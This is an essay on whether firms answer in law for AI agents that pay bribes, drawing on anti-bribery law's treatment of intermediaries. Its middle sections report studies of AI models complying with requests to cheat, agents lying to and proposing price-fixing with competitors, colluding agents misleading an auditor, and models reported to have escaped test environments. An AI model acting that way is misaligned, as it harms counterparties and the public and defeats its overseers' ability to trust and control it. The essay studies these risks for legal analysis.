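# Company liability for AI agents that transact: what anti-bribery law's treatment of intermediaries offers

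## Intermediaries in bribery law and AI agents in business

Foreign bribery means paying a public official abroad in return for business. Companies seldom pay the official directly and instead work through intermediaries, meaning anyone outside their staff through whom they deal with others, such as a sales agent, distributor or consultant. When the payment comes to light, managers tend to say they did not know about it. Lawmakers and prosecutors have been working out how to answer that excuse since 1977, when the United States passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA).

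The same excuse is now open to companies that use AI agents. An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, signing up suppliers or paying, without a person approving each step. A firm can tell one to win customers or cut purchasing costs and then look only at the results. If the agent bribes somebody along the way, a court will have to decide whether the firm answers for it, and the law on intermediaries is an obvious place to look for a rule. (Lawyers use "agent" for a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal. Software does not become an agent in that legal sense because engineers gave it the name.)

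### How a bribe travels through an intermediary

A company that wants to bribe an official has to disguise the payment in its accounts. It can do this through an intermediary, since firms pay intermediaries anyway. Suppose a sales agent would normally earn 3 percent on a $50 million contract, or $1.5 million. The firm agrees to 8 percent instead, and the agent passes the extra $2.5 million to the official. The firm's books show only a commission on a contract that it really did win. *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2020), published by the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a French bank and an American investment manager that paid a sales agent over $90 million in commissions for business in Libya. The agent spent part of that on bribes, and Libyan state institutions placed about $3.66 billion with the two firms.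 The firms later paid roughly $600 million in penalties together.

Bribe money is harder to see when the intermediary is a distributor, which buys goods, resells them and keeps the difference. Suppose distributors usually pay $85 for a device that a state hospital buys at $100. If the manufacturer lets one distributor have it for $70, the distributor has an extra $15 per device to pass to the hospital's purchasing officer, and the manufacturer's books show a discount rather than an outgoing payment. A carmaker that settled in 2010 raised bribe money partly through artificial discounts and rebates of this sort.

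Consultants bill for advice, which leaves little trace even when it is real. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) covers the guilty plea of Charles Finkel, a former executive at the Brazilian subsidiary of a Swiss security-printing company. According to prosecutors, a consulting company that Finkel owned made more than 70 payments, totaling over $14 million, to a consulting company owned by the wife of a senior tax official. The subsidiary got a five-year contract worth about $1.4 billion without competitive bidding.

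Bribes paid through intermediaries can be small. Three subsidiaries of an oil-services supplier had an agent make at least 378 payments to Nigerian customs officials, totaling about $2.1 million, or some $5,600 each on average. Using an intermediary does not by itself prove bribery. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *FCPA Liability: Minimizing Third-Party Risk* (2024) that intermediaries bring local expertise and connections, and that some countries require foreign companies to work with a local partner. A corrupt commission can look the same as a legitimate one on an invoice.

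The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which oversees the international convention against foreign bribery, has counted how often foreign bribery cases involve intermediaries. Its *Foreign Bribery Report* (2014) covered 427 enforcement actions that authorities concluded between February 1999 and June 2014. It found an intermediary in 304 of them (71 percent), slightly below its headline figure of three in four. Another 14 percent had no intermediary and 15 percent were unknown, so the share rises to about 84 percent if the unknowns are excluded. Sales agents, distributors and brokers made up 41 percent of the intermediaries, and corporate vehicles, such as subsidiaries, local consulting firms and offshore companies, made up another 35 percent. The OECD's later *Foreign Bribery and the Role of Intermediaries, Managers and Gender* (2020) covered only cases against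 companies, from January 2014 to June 2018, and found an intermediary in 93 of 115 (81 percent).

Both counts cover only bribery that authorities detected and pursued to the end, so they do not measure what share of intermediaries pay bribes. They also depend heavily on enforcement by the United States, which had punished 128 schemes in the earlier data. Germany, the next most active country, had punished 26. In the later study, a senior manager took part in 87 of the 115 cases, so when a company says it knew nothing of what its intermediary did, someone senior often did know.

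### The statutes and the routes to a firm

Seitzinger's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2004) recounts that Congress passed the FCPA after investigations in the mid-1970s uncovered slush funds and secret payments at American corporations. The Act's bribery ban for listed companies, *Prohibited foreign trade practices by issuers* in the U.S. Code, forbids them to corruptly offer, pay, promise or authorise anything of value to a foreign official in order to obtain or retain business. The ban also covers money given to "any person, while knowing" that some of it will reach an official, and a firm that is aware of a high probability of this generally counts as knowing. The payer can be convicted even if the bribe never reaches the official. A court convicted a New York property broker who gave a middleman $500,000 for an official at a sovereign wealth fund, although the middleman had no connection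 to the official and kept the cash. The law exempts small payments that speed up routine government services, such as connecting the power. It does not cover bribes between private companies, which excludes much of the misconduct that a purchasing or sales agent, human or software, might engage in.

The FCPA's accounting provisions fill part of that gap. They require listed companies to keep books that record their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail, and to maintain internal controls that give reasonable assurance that money moves only as management has authorised. Prosecutors can use these provisions without proving a bribe, and the books-and-records rule has no minimum amount. Recording a payoff as a "consulting fee" breaks that rule, whether the recipient was a minister or a private buyer. The largest example in the Department of Justice guide is a German manufacturer that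 made about $1.36 billion in suspect payments between 2001 and 2007, of which $805.5 million went to bribes and the rest to unknown purposes. Employees wrote some payment approvals on sticky notes and later removed them. The company paid over $1.6 billion to settle with American and German authorities.

The UK's Bribery Act 2010 is broader, covering bribes to private persons as well as officials and making it an offence to take a bribe. Its best-known provision is section 7, *Failure of commercial organisations to prevent bribery*. A company commits this offence if a person associated with it bribes somebody to win business for the company, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent such bribery. The official commentary on the *Bribery Act 2010* (2010) explains that section 7 applies to British firms wherever they trade and to foreign firms that carry on business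 in any part of the UK. The Act came into force in July 2011, and Spencer West's *Failure To Prevent Bribery* (2025) calls it the first of a series of British laws creating failure-to-prevent offences.

Between them these statutes give a prosecutor three routes to a firm whose intermediary paid a bribe:

- the firm's own act: the intermediary was acting for the firm, so the law treats the bribe as the firm's;
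- the firm's knowledge: it paid the intermediary knowing where some of the money would go;
- the firm's failure to prevent or control: it did not stop the bribe, or did not keep the records and controls that would have made the bribe difficult.

Courts have tested these routes less than one would expect after fifty years of enforcement. Companies usually settle to limit the penalty and avoid a conviction, which is why, according to Gibson Dunn, case law on third-party liability is sparse. In the 2014 OECD data, 69 percent of cases ended in a settlement. Much of what bribery law offers on AI agents is therefore prosecutors' reading of the statutes, which companies accepted because contesting it was too risky. A company with an AI agent and a novel defence might be more willing to contest it.

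### US enforcement since 2025

In February 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to stop opening new FCPA investigations for 180 days, with room for exceptions, and to review existing ones. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Arnold & Porter's *President Trump Presses Pause on FCPA Enforcement* (2025) reminded companies that bribery was still illegal. In June 2025 the Justice Department issued guidelines that let cases resume on narrower terms. New investigations need a senior official's approval, and priority goes to bribery that is linked to drug cartels, takes business from American companies, or affects national security. The guidelines also tell prosecutors to concentrate on misconduct by identifiable individuals and not to attribute nonspecific wrongdoing to corporate structures. That instruction is hard to apply when software carried out the bribery and no particular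 employee is clearly responsible.

Early assessments in 2026 were negative. Carrier and Carothers (2026) wrote in *The Startling Reversal of U.S. Global Anti-Corruption Policy* that the administration was erasing the gains of earlier presidencies, though they saw sources of resilience at home and abroad. Nephew (2026) argued in *A Year Later* that the pause, staffing cuts and reversals on sanctions had weakened enforcement.

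Cases did continue, mainly against individuals. A jury convicted the former investment banker Asante Berko in August 2026 over a scheme to bribe Ghanaian officials for a power-plant contract, and the trial judge let the verdict stand in October. Finkel pleaded guilty, also in October, as did Jald Jensen, a former sales manager at the aircraft-maintenance company BizJet, more than fourteen years after BizJet settled its own case. Alongside these pleas, Morrison Foerster reports a corporate settlement in Brazil, where a Swiss banknote-printing company agreed to pay about R$69.2 million over contracts with the state mint. On 16 November the Justice Department announced its first action under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, a 2023 law aimed at officials who demand bribes. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) warns that such cases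 may draw attention to companies that dealt with the official, even if they were not initially under investigation.

A firm reassured by current US enforcement priorities could still be prosecuted under a later administration. Prosecutors have five years to bring a bribery charge under the FCPA and six for a criminal accounting violation, and requests for evidence from abroad can suspend these periods for up to three years. A bribe paid in December 2026 will still be chargeable in late 2031, under another president. Section 7 of the UK Bribery Act also applies to any American company that carries on business in the UK, regardless of US priorities.

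### AI agents and the parties around them

A person gives an AI agent a goal in ordinary language and tools such as an email account, a web browser, the purchasing system, and perhaps authority to pay. The model selects an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the process repeats until the model concludes that the goal is met or reaches a limit. The firm sets the limits. It can cap spending, require a signature above some amount, or restrict the agent to approved suppliers, but each of these reduces the speed that made the agent worth having.

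In late 2026 consumers can connect a personal agent to their email and payment accounts and have it compare prices, buy things or book travel. Firms can delegate longer chains of work. On the buying side, an agent may look for suppliers, ask for quotes, negotiate price and delivery, place the order, check the invoice and release the payment. On the selling side, it may answer enquiries, set discounts and grant refunds. Bribery schemes use several of these same functions. An agent that can set a distributor's discount or pay a consultant's invoice could fund a bribe without any contact with an official.

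A transaction by an AI agent involves four roles. The developer builds the model or the agent product. The deployer is the firm that uses the agent in its own business, such as a maker of hospital scanners that wants more sales abroad. The user is whoever gives the agent its instructions, which at the scanner company is a regional sales manager and for a personal shopping agent is the consumer. The counterparty is whoever the agent deals with, which for the scanner company could be a distributor, a hospital's purchasing office or another AI agent. One company can have two of these roles, as when a developer uses its own agent to buy supplies.

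Who runs the agent matters a great deal. If the scanner company runs it, no outside person stands between the company and the deal. The company chose the goal, granted the access and can read the logs, so the agent's place in the business is closer to an employee's than to a consultant's. If a distributor uses its own AI agent to sell the scanners, the distributor is both the deployer and an ordinary intermediary. The statutes already deal with the distributor, and the software is one more thing for the scanner company to ask about. Outsourced services fall in between. For example, a vendor might run a purchasing agent on its own servers, under the scanner company's instructions and with the scanner company's money. The label in the contract then matters little compared with who sets the goal, who can see what the agent does and who can stop it.

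AI agents resemble the intermediaries in bribery law because in both cases a firm sets a target and gains from acts that it neither performs nor watches. A sales agent on commission earns nothing unless the contract comes in, and an AI agent told to close as many sales as possible is under similar pressure. In both cases, too, looking closely costs money and may reveal something the firm would rather not know. But the OECD figure on senior managers is a reason for caution about the comparison. In most of those cases, someone inside the company was party to what the intermediary carried out or helped to hide. An AI agent might pay a bribe that no human decided on, leaving much less evidence for a prosecutor who has to prove what the firm knew.

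As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have brought a bribery case over an AI agent's conduct. This is weak evidence that bribery through AI agents does not occur, because foreign bribery cases take years. Those that ended in 2013 had taken 7.3 years on average, according to the OECD, and AI agents that can spend a company's money have not existed for nearly that long.

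## How AI agents behave when misconduct pays

A deployer whose AI agent paid a bribe will probably argue that it could not have foreseen it. The strength of that argument depends on what was already known about such agents, and by late 2026 researchers had learned a fair amount. Little of the research concerns bribery directly, and most of it comes from experiments with money-sharing games, dice and simulated shops, some using human intermediaries and some using software.

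### Experiments with human go-betweens

Economists studied how delegation affects people's conduct before AI agents existed. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three laboratory experiments in which one player, the principal, could share money with a recipient. Principals either repeatedly decided the split themselves or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals who used agents could get a selfish split without choosing it themselves, by continuing to hire agents who chose it.

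*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured who gets blamed for an unfair split. Students in Zurich, in groups of four, divided 20 points worth 3 Swiss francs each. Player A could choose a fair split (5 points each), choose an unfair one (9 each for A and B, 1 each for the other two), or leave the decision to B. One of the two remaining players could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others. When A chose the unfair split, these players took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, they took 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. Only 17 percent of A players delegated when nobody could punish, but 56 percent did when punishment was possible. In that case, delegating also earned A the most, an expected 5.93 points, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

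One variant of the game is closer to software. Here A could leave the decision to a computerised die, which everybody knew would pick the unfair split 40 percent of the time. When it did, the other players took 2.98 points from A. That is less than the 4.64 they took when A was unfair in person, but more than twice what they took when A had delegated to a human. So A could shift some of the blame onto a device, though much less than onto a person. (A die does not represent what it is choosing. People might put more of the blame on an AI model that can explain why a bribe is illegal, but the experiment predates such models.)

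Neither of these games involves a crime, but Drugov, Hamman and Serra (2013) built one around a bribe in *Intermediaries in Corruption*. A "citizen" could offer an "official" money for a service worth 16 units to the citizen, or about $4. If the official accepted, a bystander lost 15 units. The researchers compared citizens who made the offer directly with citizens who had to go through an intermediary. The intermediary was a person with no decisions to make, who kept one unit as commission and passed on the rest, according to the instructions published with the paper.

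Bribery increased even though this kind of intermediary has no contacts to sell and no skill at hiding money. The researchers concluded that the intermediary made bribery morally easier for both sides. Drugov said in *Intermediaries Increase Corruption*, an article from the Spanish science news service SINC, that the team had not expected a passive intermediary to have any effect. Citizens who bribed through one were also more likely to rate their own conduct as fair, and the bystanders judged them less harshly.

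The sums in these games were small, and a player who delegated risked a few francs rather than prison. Still, the bribery result shows that an intermediary can add to corruption without being corrupt. If a person who merely carries the money has this effect, software that does the same might have it too.

### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025) reports 13 experiments on dishonesty when people delegate to AI. The first two main studies used an old test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning one cent for a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Everyone saw the same ten rolls. Reporting them truthfully paid 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes paid 60 cents.

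In Study 1 the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report for themselves or to have a program do it. They gave the second group one of three ways to instruct the program:

- write a rule for each number on the die, such as "if 1, report 1";
- choose one of three sets of example reports to train it on, which were honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes;
- set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

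Study 2 repeated this with 801 people, but those offered the program could decline it and report for themselves. About half accepted. People were no more likely to hand over the task when the instructions could be vague, although the researchers had expected them to be. The option to be vague did affect what people asked the program to do.

| How the rolls were reported | People in Study 1 | People in Study 2 (those who delegated) | Honest, both studies |
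|---|---|---|---|
| By the participant | 152 | 205 (no program offered) | about 95% |
| Program with explicit rules | 142 | 104 | about 75% |
| Program with chosen training data | 150 | 103 | about 50% |
| Program with a goal dial | 153 | 99 | about 15% |

Someone who turns a program's dial towards profit doesn't have to spell out the lie, as they would by writing "if 1, report 6", and can tell themselves that the program worked out the rest. A sales manager who tells an AI agent to close as many deals as possible is doing something much more like turning the dial.

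The 15 percent figure needs some care because the researchers counted every position short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, so a person who left the dial in the middle without much thought counts as dishonest. The finding held when they changed the dial's labels and when they separately analyzed the reported totals. Another limit is that Studies 1 and 2 measured only what people asked for, since the "machine" was a simple program that followed its settings.

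In a supplementary experiment, participants gave no instructions and picked an agent based on its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A firm that chooses sales agents or AI products purely on past results could likewise end up with a dishonest one.

### Whether language models comply

In Study 3, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, both for a human agent and for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no significant difference between those meant for humans and those meant for machines. The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 people, who earned a bonus for following them, and to OpenAI's GPT-4. When the principal wanted full cheating, 42 percent of the humans complied, while GPT-4 complied in 93 percent of cases,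 according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

The team then tried more models on the requests for full cheating. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time. (GPT-4 has two figures because the second test used only instructions written for machines and ran each of them several times.)

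They also tested three warnings: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting. They placed each warning either in the system prompt, where a developer or deployer writes standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 became mostly honest under all six combinations. The three newer models still cheated in most cases under five of them, and became mostly honest only when the flat prohibition came at the end of the request. A deployer that pastes its code of conduct into the system prompt is relying on something close to the general reminder.

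Study 4 used tax reporting instead of dice rolls. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 percent of the declared amount to the Red Cross as tax. When asked to evade the whole tax for someone else, people complied 26 percent of the time and GPT-4 complied 61 percent of the time. In this study, principals did want slightly more evasion from machines, intending them to declare 82.9 percent of income on average, against 85.0 percent for human agents. The flat prohibition at the end of the request again worked best.

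The researchers suggest that the models complied less often here because tax evasion is widely known to be wrong. Bribing an official is too, so a model may refuse an open request for a bribe more often than it refused to misreport dice rolls. This would help less with a request to pay a consultant 8 percent instead of 3, which doesn't openly mention a bribe.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the newest of the four models, Llama 3.3, came out in December 2024, so 98 percent can't be taken as a rate for the agents that firms use in December 2026. The figure also measures how often the models obeyed, because in every case a human had asked for the cheating. That written request would be the best evidence against the firm. A court would have a harder time with a case in which the deployer asked the agent only for profit.

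### Agents told only to make money

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied AI agents in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which several agents, usually four, run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, buys stock, sets prices and can email its competitors. The agents were told to run the business profitably and were given no instructions to behave ethically or unethically.

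Across 20 runs with 13 models, the agents sent each other 2,583 emails. Li and colleagues classed 12.6 percent of these as misaligned because they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to coordinate prices. False claims, which the researchers could check against the simulation's records, were the most common. In one price-fixing email, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to a competitor that both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and added that several operators were already discussing this. The model's earlier reasoning included the approach to the competitor next to a stock order, as another of the day's tasks.

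The 12.6 percent figure is a share of messages, not a rate of offences, because an email that proposes a price is not yet an agreement to fix it. An AI model classified the emails, though the researchers checked the results by repeating the process with models from two other companies. Even so, this is probably the most useful figure available to a court, since nobody had set out to induce misconduct. Li and colleagues mention earlier tests that were designed to induce it, in which OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 broke rules covertly in 8.7 and 13.0 percent of cases. The percentages are similar, even though one study counted emails and the other counted test episodes.

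Over a simulated year, 74.7 percent of the agents sent at least one misaligned email. The agents averaged about 33 emails each, so if every email had independently carried a 12.6 percent risk of being misaligned, nearly all of them would have sent one. About a quarter did not, so either the misconduct was concentrated in certain agents or some agents wrote very little. A deployer's own agent may be much better or much worse than the average.

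An agent that had just received a misaligned email also had 1.65 times the odds of replying with one, which would raise a rate of 12.6 percent to about 19 percent. The odds were 1.58 times as high when stock was low. These are correlations, but they match a pattern familiar to sales managers, whose staff cut corners when they are short of something and when the other side does it first. Models that made more money were no more or less prone to misconduct, so a firm cannot count on avoiding the problem by choosing a more profitable model.

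Other commercial simulations found similar behaviour but give less detail on rates. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), GPT-5.1 agents sold services where only the seller knows what the customer needs, as in car repair. The sellers were dishonest both by default and when told to maximise their own gain, but less so when told to care about others. When trading lasted several rounds, the AI buyers looked mostly at price and seldom punished a cheating seller, so a deployer should not expect an AI counterparty to report cheating. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also found strategic deception among bargaining agents, and warned that it could appear in real markets if firms train agents to maximise financial returns.

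Whether an AI agent takes part in misconduct can depend as much on how somebody describes the misconduct as on what it is. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), researchers offered agents running on 12 models a tool for colluding secretly against other players. Some agents acknowledged that the tool was unfair and took it anyway. An agent that refused the tool when the offer called it unfair could accept it when the offer left that out. Similarly, an agent that would refuse to pay a bribe may approve the same payment if it is called a "market access fee".

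An agent's history with a partner can change its behaviour too. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied pairs of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, under a rule against accepting a partner's work without seeing the log. Agents from pairs that had got used to ignoring the rule accepted such work in 50 of 60 verdicts, compared with 5 of 60 for agents whose memory had been wiped. The habit hardly spread to other misconduct. The colluding agents accepted work that might be wrong in only 2 of 27 episodes. They also told an auditor that the log had not arrived, which a human colluder would be unlikely to volunteer. The paper describes this part of the study as exploratory, and it covers only one model. If the finding holds more widely, a firm that tests a fresh copy of its agent could miss how the same agent behaves after six months with one supplier.

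### Tests of bribery

Few studies seem to have tested bribery itself directly. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) comes nearest. It had AI agents run simulated governments and recorded bribery and kickbacks among the results, but this mainly concerns taking bribes. A test of paying them would give an AI sales agent a budget, a contract to win and an official who hints that a payment would help.

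Without such a test, a deployer can fairly argue that nobody has established how often AI agents bribe. The deployer would find it harder to argue that misconduct of any kind was unforeseeable, because anyone who gave an agent a profit target and no rules of conduct in late 2026 could have read that such agents had lied to competitors and proposed fixing prices. The law of knowledge determines how specific a firm's foresight must be and whether knowing of such a rate can count as awareness of a high probability.

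### Incidents outside the laboratory

*When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments in the preceding weeks, reached the open internet and breached other organisations, without any human telling them to. Because this happened during testing, it is poor evidence of how often an agent in a purchasing department would harm an outsider. But it was public and involved models from two of the leading developers, so a deployer who later claims never to have imagined an agent harming an outsider without instructions will not be very convincing.

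Similar problems arose earlier with simpler commercial software. Köbis and colleagues mention a ride-hailing system that urged drivers to relocate in order to create artificial surge prices. They also cite a review-writing tool that US regulators sanctioned because it produced specific false claims from vague guidance. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development adds a rental-pricing tool that was sold as a way to maximise profit and became the subject of price-fixing allegations. According to the institute, the pricing systems had probably been given only a loosely defined profit goal, with no instruction to cheat.

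### Rates that change with the model and the test

All of the measured rates of misconduct come from artificial settings, so they could be higher or lower than the rates in real use, by an unknown amount. An agent in a vending game may treat bluffing as part of the game, as people do in poker, and behave better with real customers. A model that recognises a test may behave better in the test than it would at work.

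*CheatBench* (2026) covers ten categories of task and concludes that current agents "often cheat", but its results also depended on the framing of the task, the tools available to the agent and the software it ran in. A deployer controls most of these conditions in its own business. It can therefore argue that a published rate does not describe its agent, and a prosecutor can reply that the deployer chose the settings that affect how often its agent cheats.

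In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 recent models small budgets to buy data and found that differences between models can be enormous. The payments were real, usually fractions of a cent to a few cents, but the sellers were simulated. Some sellers tried to cheat, for example by charging twice for the same item or quoting more than the list price. The agents were the victims in this study, but an agent that pays whatever a seller asks will also not stop a manager who wants to overpay a consultant.

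The agents paid a second time in 52 of 108 cases where a seller asked them to, and accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the list price. On the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers, GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 and GPT-6 Luna passed two, so the collusion among Luna agents might not appear with Astra. Of two Claude models from Anthropic, Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay twice, and Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Chen and colleagues ran each task only once per model, and their company, BlockRun, operates the gateway through which the models ran. Both are reasons for some caution about the exact scores, but differences this large between models are unlikely to be due to chance.

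A firm that switches models to save money may therefore be replacing one that buys carefully with one that doesn't, and it won't be able to tell from the product's name. Ordinary use may not reveal the difference either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 tasks about buying within a budget but failed 19 of the 26 with a dishonest seller. A firm that had tried it only on purchases like the budget tasks would have had no reason to expect those failures.

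## Deciding whether the agent's act counts as the firm's

Before a court can hold a company liable for paying a bribe, it must decide that the payment was the company's act, a step lawyers call attribution. The rules for attributing human agents' acts are old and mostly settled. Some of them fit AI agents easily and others hardly at all, and much of the argument about AI liability is over which rules to use.

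### How a human agent's act becomes the firm's

American courts often take these rules from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the common law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners. An agent has actual authority for an act if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. If the hospital-scanner company tells a sales representative to offer discounts of up to 10 percent, a sale at 8 percent off binds the company. Managers rarely authorise a bribe explicitly, but authority can be implied. A manager who hears that a hospital director "needs looking after", and then raises the local consultant's fee, has arguably authorised the consultant to bribe the director.

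Apparent authority protects outsiders. If the company gives the representative a title, an email address and a price list, a hospital that reasonably relies on them can hold the company to a 15 percent discount the representative offered, even if the company had privately set a lower limit. An AI agent that writes from the company's own email address creates much the same impression of authority.

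A company can also adopt an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If it learns that someone paid an official without permission and keeps the resulting contract anyway, it may have ratified the payment. But a company must know the important facts to ratify an act, so one that never opens its agent's logs can claim that it ratified nothing.

Vicarious liability requires none of this. It makes a firm answer for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their work, authorised or not. American federal courts have applied the idea to crimes since 1909, when the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates its managers had paid. The employee must have meant, at least in part, to benefit the firm, but the firm can be convicted even if it had forbidden the conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent in Portland threatened to drop a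 supplier that would not contribute to a local tourism association. His managers had told him not to take part in the boycott of such suppliers, and he admitted he had disobeyed them out of anger at the supplier's representative. The appeal court still upheld the company's conviction.

English criminal law is narrower. Since December 2023 it has attributed bribery and other economic crimes to a firm if a senior manager commits them while acting within actual or apparent authority. An AI agent is not a senior manager, so this rule makes the firm liable for the agent's bribe only if a senior manager took part in the crime.

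### How much control makes someone an agent

The FCPA applies to a company's "officer, director, employee, or agent" but does not define "agent". The prosecution of Lawrence Hoskins tested how much control a company must have over someone for that person to be its agent. Hoskins was a senior executive at the British subsidiary of Alstom, a French power company, and worked on assignment for another Alstom company in France. Prosecutors said he helped Alstom's Connecticut subsidiary hire consultants to bribe Indonesian officials over a $118 million power-plant project. Alstom pleaded guilty in 2014 and paid $772 million.

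The FCPA did not reach the British and French subsidiaries, and an appeal court ruled in 2018 that prosecutors could not get around this by charging Hoskins as a conspirator. They had to show that he was an agent of the American subsidiary. A jury found that he was, but the trial judge set aside the bribery convictions, finding too little evidence that the American subsidiary controlled him (Man and Gilmore, 2021, *United States v. Hoskins*). The appeal court upheld that decision in August 2022, by two votes to one. Hoskins had worked with the subsidiary on hiring the consultants, but helping a company with its scheme does not make someone its agent unless the company has a right to control what they do.

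If control were the whole test, a deployer's own AI agent would qualify more easily than almost any human intermediary, since the deployer can redirect it or switch it off halfway through a task. The American subsidiary had no comparable power over Hoskins. The case is more helpful to a company whose distributor uses an AI agent. If the scanner company cannot instruct or stop the distributor's software, it can argue that neither the software nor the distributor was acting under its control. (That would not help if it paid the distributor knowing where the money would go, because the ban on payments through "any person" does not require agency.)

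Man and Gilmore, who are defence lawyers, argue that Congress meant "agent" even more narrowly, to cover only people a company hires specifically to pay bribes, who would know that this was their role. An AI sales agent that came up with a bribe by itself would fall outside this definition. The appeal court did not need to rule on the definition because both sides had agreed to use the common-law meaning.

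The common-law meaning also raises a problem that did not arise in Hoskins's case. The Restatement's definition, quoted in full in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), requires one person to agree that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other to consent. Software is not a person and does not consent in the legal sense.

### Tool, legal agent or something new

The Restatement says that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. It treats programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions unexpectedly, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other instrumentality.

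American contract law takes the same approach. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, confusingly calls a program that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent". Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew the terms. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, provided that the law attributes the program's action to the person it binds. So if the scanner company's purchasing agent orders 500 detectors instead of 50, the company will usually have bought 500. The model law's drafters described such a program as a tool, but they foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and left courts free to adapt the definition.

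Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, defend something close to the tool answer. They argue that AI agents are "fundamentally software", so applying agency law to them directly is a mistake. They would instead use agency law as a list of harms to avoid, then look for engineering that avoids them. They also find that computer scientists have neglected the duty of loyalty that a human agent owes, and want developers to include it when they train models. Much of the engineering consists of application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another. A payment API can reject any payee that is not on an approved list, for example, whereas a person with a chequebook can ignore the list. This approach seems right about access, but the API would still allow a payment to an approved consultant who passes the money to an official.

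The main alternative is to treat an AI agent as if it were a legal agent or employee, without pretending that it is a person. *Employed Algorithms* (2023), by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, proposes a version of this. If a company has substantial control over an algorithm and benefits substantially from it, the company should answer for the harm the algorithm does as if a human employee had done it. A firm would then be unable to reduce its liability by replacing staff with software, and a court could use the existing cases on scope of employment instead of starting again with cases about machinery.

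Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify problems with AI agents. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use, what it must report back, and whether it can pass work to other agents. Lawyers have dealt with such gaps between human principals and agents for centuries, by rewarding good conduct, monitoring, and punishing breaches. Kolt doubts that these remedies will work on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale, and argues that new technical and legal infrastructure is needed. Supervising an AI agent as one would a salesperson may therefore be inadequate.

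*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper submitted to a machine-learning conference for 2026, rejects the analogy more firmly. It begins with the fact that several parties steer an AI agent. One company trains the model, another may host it, a third wraps it in a product, and the user adds a request. Software that has to follow all of these instructions at once cannot give one principal the undivided loyalty that a human agent owes. The software also cannot be a subagent of the company that provides it, because a subagent is personally liable and software has no assets to lose. In the paper's example, an imaginary literary agency uses AI to pitch authors' books to publishers. The agency is the authors' legal agent and is fully responsible for what its software does.

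This describes outsourced services well, where the vendor is the intermediary and the software is the tool it uses. The point about loyalty matters less for bribery, because an AI agent that pays an official to win its deployer a contract is, if anything, too loyal to the deployer. The people it harms are rival bidders and the public.

A lawmaker could instead make AI agents legal persons that hold property and are liable for their own acts. Lawyers have discussed the idea since at least 1992, when Lawrence Solum published an article on legal personhood for artificial intelligences, and Wyoming already lets organisations run by software register as companies. For bribery, this looks like the worst of the three answers unless the owner has to fund or insure the agent. Otherwise a firm could give its agent a small budget and let it take the blame, much as firms now use offshore companies.

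### Crimes that require intent

If the law treats the agent as the firm's tool, the payment is the firm's own act, and nobody needs to argue about scope of employment. This approach is harder to apply to offences that require a guilty mind. The FCPA's bribery ban covers only payments made "corruptly", which roughly means intending to get an official to misuse their position.

| Status of the AI agent | Whose act is the bribe? | Where could the corrupt intent come from? |
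|---|---|---|
| Tool | The firm's own | A person at the firm |
| Treated as a legal agent | The agent's, attributed to the firm | A person at the firm, or a new rule that counts what the software did as intent |
| New legal person | The agent's own, unless a statute also attributes it to the firm | Whatever the statute creating the category provides |

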